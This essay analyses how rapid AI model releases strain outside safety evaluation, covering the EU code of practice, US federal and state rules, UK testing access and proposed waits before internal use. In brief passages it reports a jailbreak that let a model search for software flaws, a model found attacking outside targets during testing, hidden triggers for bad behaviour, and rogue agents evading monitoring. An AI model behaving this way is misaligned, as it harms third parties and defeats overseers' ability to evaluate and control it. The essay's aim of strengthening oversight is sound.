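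If developers can no longer rule out the threshold capability in any new model, however, they will treat all new models the same, and the threshold will no longer separate the more dangerous ones from the rest. They would then need higher thresholds with stricter requirements, written before any model gets close to them.

The rule also depends on what counts as ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had inconclusive tests for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, but it treated only Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold. To treat such results consistently, a developer would have to specify in advance what evidence it needs to rule out a crossing, and let someone who isn't responsible for the launch reject its conclusion.

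## Which rules could secure a minimum of scrutiny?

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and close competition gives it a reason to. A legal minimum for every developer would weaken that reason, because no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting four weeks before a launch if all of them had to. The European Union has come closest to setting such a minimum. American states mostly require disclosure, the US government has relied on case-by-case pressure, and British testers depend on the companies' cooperation.

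### The European code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Regulators presume a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It can instead show that another method meets the law.

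Developers who sign the code promise a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part, with enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code mentions 20 business days only as an example of a period suitable "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", so a developer may argue that its own case needs less, though this would be hard to justify for a new frontier model. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, has the same figure for substantially novel systems, according to miclchen.

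Four provisions could reduce what a company has to do if it releases a model every 14 days.

| Provision | What the company may do | Effect of a 14-day schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models | Skip outside evaluation if the model is as safe as a reference model, or safer | Covers minor releases only |
| Shortage of evaluators | Skip outside evaluation if an early search finds nobody qualified | The company's own launches help cause the shortage |
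| Late reports | Send the full report up to 15 business days late, if regulators think it is acting in good faith | The next model can launch a week before the report on the last one arrives |
| Six-monthly updates | Skip the update if a more capable model is due in less than a month | Routine updates may never happen |

The exemption for similar models is fairly well designed. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially raise it. The reference model must have had a full assessment or have been on sale before the code came out in July 2025, so small gains can't add up through a chain of lightly checked models. Models from before that date qualify as references without a full assessment, but few new frontier models could pass as no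 more capable than one from early 2025.

The exemption for a shortage of evaluators is much weaker. A developer that cannot find evaluators after searching early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, may launch without them if it allows for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. Faster releases across the industry keep evaluators busy, so they turn down more work and developers can use this exemption more often.

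The other two provisions reduce what regulators know. A developer that sends its full report late must still explain at once why it considers the risks acceptable, but the detailed test results and any outside evaluators' reports can come later. The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models, so a company that releases a better model every two weeks will rarely have one that stays in that group for six months. The company must still send an update after a serious incident or a material change to a model.

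The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A month after that date, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo Research had tested for three days. The start of enforcement therefore did not give every outside evaluator four weeks. This doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is only an example and other outsiders also tested Astra.

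Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's yearly revenue would be about $67 billion, making its maximum fine about $2 billion. By the rough measure used earlier, delaying a model costs Anthropic about $18 million a day in postponed revenue, or $500 million over 28 days. A company that cared only about money would skip a 28-day wait if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below 25 percent. The Commission's power to recall a model may deter such a company more, since a recall would undo the launch.

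### What a 28-day window asks of evaluators

Suppose a company launches a model every 14 days, and the law requires 28 days of outside testing (20 business days) before each launch. The number of evaluations running at once is the length of the window divided by the time between launches:

28 / 14 = 2.

Under the rule, the company has to finish each model four weeks before the launch, but it can still launch one every two weeks. Customers get each model up to four weeks later than they otherwise would.

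The burden on the evaluators is larger. If each evaluation takes five people four weeks of full-time work, it uses 800 hours, and with a launch every two weeks, ten people have to be at work at any moment. The 26 evaluations in a year take 20,800 hours, which at about 1,700 working hours per person requires about 12 staff for one company, or 37 for three companies on the same schedule. Weekly launches would double these numbers.

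An evaluator with only five people available would have to split them between two models. Each model would still get its 28 days, but only 400 hours of work. The company would be following the rule even though outside scrutiny per release had fallen by half. A minimum therefore has to cover staff and access as well as days. The European code requires adequate staffing, although a developer may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that their staffing is adequate.

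Overlapping evaluations also mean that testers find a problem in one model when the next is nearly finished. Suppose they find a flaw on day 20 of the first model's window, when the second model has been in testing for six days and probably has the same flaw. If the company repairs both at once and both windows restart, both models will be ready on day 48. The company would probably drop the older one, so a company on a fast schedule can lose less by giving up on a flawed model.

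At an assumed $200 an hour, an evaluation would cost $160,000 plus computing, which is less than 1 percent of what one day's delay costs Anthropic by the measure above. Trained evaluators are much scarcer than the money to pay them. Developers could pay a fee for each release into a common fund, much as drug companies pay fees to the FDA. The money for training and hiring evaluators would then grow with the number of launches, and no evaluator would depend on one developer for its income.

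### How the company could respond

The company could keep its schedule and help pay for more evaluators. It could also change what it releases or what it calls a release.

| Response | Launches a year | Outside evaluations a year | Evaluators at work at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the schedule | 26 | 26 | 10 |
| Make half as many new versions | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Make the same changes but launch them in pairs | 13 | 13 | 5, with more to check each time |
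| Call every second launch a minor update | 26 | 13 | 5 |

Making fewer versions is best for safety, because a team of realistic size can then fully evaluate every launch. The company has little reason to make fewer unless evaluators are scarce and the law forbids launching without them.

Bundling changes causes problems that software engineers know well. When a company freezes releases after a failure, bugs and security holes go unrepaired, and when the freeze ends, the waiting changes all reach users at once, according to *The Freeze Paradox*, a talk by two Netflix employees at QCon San Francisco in November 2026. A fault in a large bundle is also harder to trace.

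The comparison is imperfect because a freeze by itself adds no tests, while a bundled AI model would go through the full 28 days. Bundling is therefore acceptable for new abilities but a bad way to handle repairs. A rule with a fixed window needs a faster route for changes that only fix a safety problem, as the FDA has for medical devices.

Relabelling is the hardest response to detect. A regulator who looked only at evaluations would see 13 a year and five busy evaluators, just as if the company had slowed down. The regulator would also have to count launches, including previews for selected customers, and decide which launches are minor.

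A company that follows the European code must finish a new assessment before it releases a deliberate change to a model it already sells, if the change materially affects what the model can do or tends to do. This applies whatever the company calls the changed model. Such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. The company still judges first whether a change is material, but regulators can ask for the evidence.

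### American federal power

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling on AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that handed over a model two days before launch could still say it had taken part.

The government soon went further than the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes what happened after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let the model search for software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. On 12 June, the government barred people who were not US citizens from using Fable 5 and its twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it cut off access for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and argued that other public models could give attackers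 as much help.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

Four days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Both companies asked for a standard process.

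These episodes involved a power that outside evaluators lack, the power to stop a launch. The government took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release and did not need a long investigation to do so. But it acted because another company had happened to find a jailbreak, and there was no published standard from which Anthropic could learn in advance what would count as safe enough. Evaluators also gained no guaranteed time with the next model.

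A government that decides case by case can also decide for reasons unrelated to safety. The Trump administration had already punished Anthropic for limiting how officials could use its models. A developer might therefore put more effort into good relations with the White House than into better tests. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

A fast schedule would strain this arrangement as well. If the government used its full 30 days and a company launched a model every 14 days, officials would be reviewing two or three of that company's models at any time. They would have to hire more testers, examine each model less closely, or delay launches.

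### American state laws

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly through disclosure, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developers with the main duties | Those with frontier models and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with frontier models and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
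| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Undergo an independent audit every year |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The state, using the auditors' findings |

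California requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it may lawfully report that none did. A company that launches every 14 days can therefore avoid a report only by calling a change insubstantial, but it can still test each model less if it reports that accurately.

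Under SB 53, developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Because the summaries are due at set intervals, a company can't escape this duty by changing its release schedule.

The California attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes the framework's promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, because a promise to test "regularly" is harder to break than a promise to test within three months. Anthropic removed its fourfold trigger for new tests in February 2026, the month after the law took effect. The law may have had nothing to do with it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dropped their numerical triggers the year before.

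The fines are also small. If each day of delay costs Anthropic $18 million, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about 80 minutes of delay. Large companies may obey anyway, to protect their reputations and their standing with other regulators.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a company would release about 12 new models between annual audits. An audit can't stop a bad launch that happened ten months earlier, but the prospect of being audited may discourage a company from making one.

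Auditors who check only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one. If the law also required 20 business days of outside testing for each major model, auditors could check compliance with that rule from a list of dates.

### Britain's loss of access

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and no British law requires developers to give it access. In their statement on the final European code, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the institute's ability to recruit leading researchers, but noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

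On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company had given the institute its usual early access. Kelly cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when his article appeared.

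Anthropic had already withheld Claude Fable 5.1 from the institute earlier that month, but the institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

The US government has a reasonable interest in being first to learn what an American model can do to computer networks, and that might justify a short head start. But if American officials take 14 days and British officials then take 20 business days (28 calendar days), the two reviews take 42 days. A company that produces a model every 14 days would have three newer ones by then. If both governments tested at the same time, they would finish in 28 days.

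Excluding the second government also removes a different set of tests. The UK institute found Astra attacking outside targets after OpenAI's own test had found no such attacks. To avoid this, the two governments could agree that each may start testing on the same day, with American officials deciding who sees the most sensitive results.

### Matching access to the size of the jump

If a rule requires the same checks for every release, small updates get too much scrutiny and large advances too little. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, with the level depending on how much more capable the new model is. They intend the levels to show what "appropriate" access could mean under the European code.

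| Level | When it might be suitable | What evaluators can do | What they learn from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor update, or a model with low risk | Query the model, including a version without refusals, and read its reasoning | Basic facts about training and the system's tools, and more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | A significant jump in capability | Also train it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
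| 3 | A much larger jump, especially if the launch depends on the result | Also examine and alter its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Few evaluators have had 20 business days, so even the lowest level is more than many now get. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already provide level 2 without much security risk. They had only public information about current practice, and they acknowledge that people can read the code in different ways.

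Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short evaluation. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may need thousands of queries to see a rare answer. If that answer is a single word, an evaluator who can see the probability of each word can read how often the model would give it. This helps much less when the model works alone for hours, because many different sequences of actions can lead to the same harmful result. More time can't always make up for limited access, because evaluators may never find a hidden trigger for bad behaviour just by sending queries.

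Developers object that access can leak secrets. An evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out parts of its design, and an evaluator who works with several developers may carry know-how between them. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and letting them read sensitive documents only on site. Setting this up takes staff time, which is scarce at a company with a launch every two weeks. A standing arrangement with the same evaluators would save much of the work.

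Choosing a level also requires estimating the size of the jump before anyone has tested the model thoroughly. A developer that underestimates the jump will give evaluators too little access to discover the mistake. A rule could avoid this by starting every new frontier model at level 2 and allowing level 1 only if light tests show that the model is close to the last one that had a full evaluation. Evaluators should also be able to ask an outside body for a higher level when early results surprise them.

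### A fixed wait before internal use

The European code requires its full assessment only before a model goes on the market. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes an earlier restriction, under which a company could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed.

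Under annawang's proposal, a company would first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Lawmakers would start with a 10-day wait and might raise it to 90 days as models develop faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking training because that would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

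The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period, so a series of small gains would eventually trigger it. Weak models would be exempt, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

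The hash would close a gap in current testing. A company couldn't test an early checkpoint and then use a different one unnoticed, because training the model further after filing would change the weights and therefore the hash. But the hash covers only the weights, so it would stay the same if a company gave the model better tools or supporting software, which can greatly increase what the model can do.

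A wait that restarts after every change could also discourage repairs. If testers find a moderate flaw on day 25 of 28, the company can fix it and wait another 28 days, or argue that the flaw is tolerable and finish the wait in three. A shorter second wait for changes that only repair a flaw would give the company less reason to leave the flaw in place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a similar rule in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development overall. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

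Gould and Bostock object that such a wait would slow AI development very little. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Researchers would continue working with the newest model that had completed its wait, which would be only slightly less capable than the latest one. As with the 28-day window above, each model would arrive later, but new models would keep arriving at the same rate.

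This objection is strong if the wait is meant to gain years of preparation, but weak if it is meant to secure a minimum of scrutiny. A 60-day wait would give testers about 43 business days, more than twice the European figure, before staff started to rely on the model. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days. Either period helps only if people use it for testing, so the law would also have to specify the tests and who runs them.

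A wait before internal use could also widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows. *Beware delaying public deployment* gave a similar warning about delays to public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests that only time in public use should count towards the wait, so a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had used it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company whose monitoring can't catch a customer making a biological weapon can't rely on that monitoring to catch rogue agents in its own data centre.

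His argument is convincing about monitoring but less so about refusals. A model that criminals can trick into giving dangerous advice may still be safe for a small group of vetted staff to use. The amendment would give a company a new reason to rush its release, because the 90 days would start only then. It would therefore need a fixed period of testing before release. If that period were the European 28 days, the company would wait 118 days in all before it could use the model for research.

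In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waits before deployment with a cap on the share of computing power a company spends on making its models more capable. They think the cap is about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap might give testers more time between models, but a company could obey it without testing anything.

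A law could also hold a model back until its developer convinces outside auditors that it is safe, rather than for a fixed time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on loose judgment under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. But a developer could also release a dangerous model unchanged after a fixed wait. Lawmakers could start with a fixed wait, which an auditor can enforce by checking a date, and let auditors extend it when tests find something serious or can't settle whether the model is safe.
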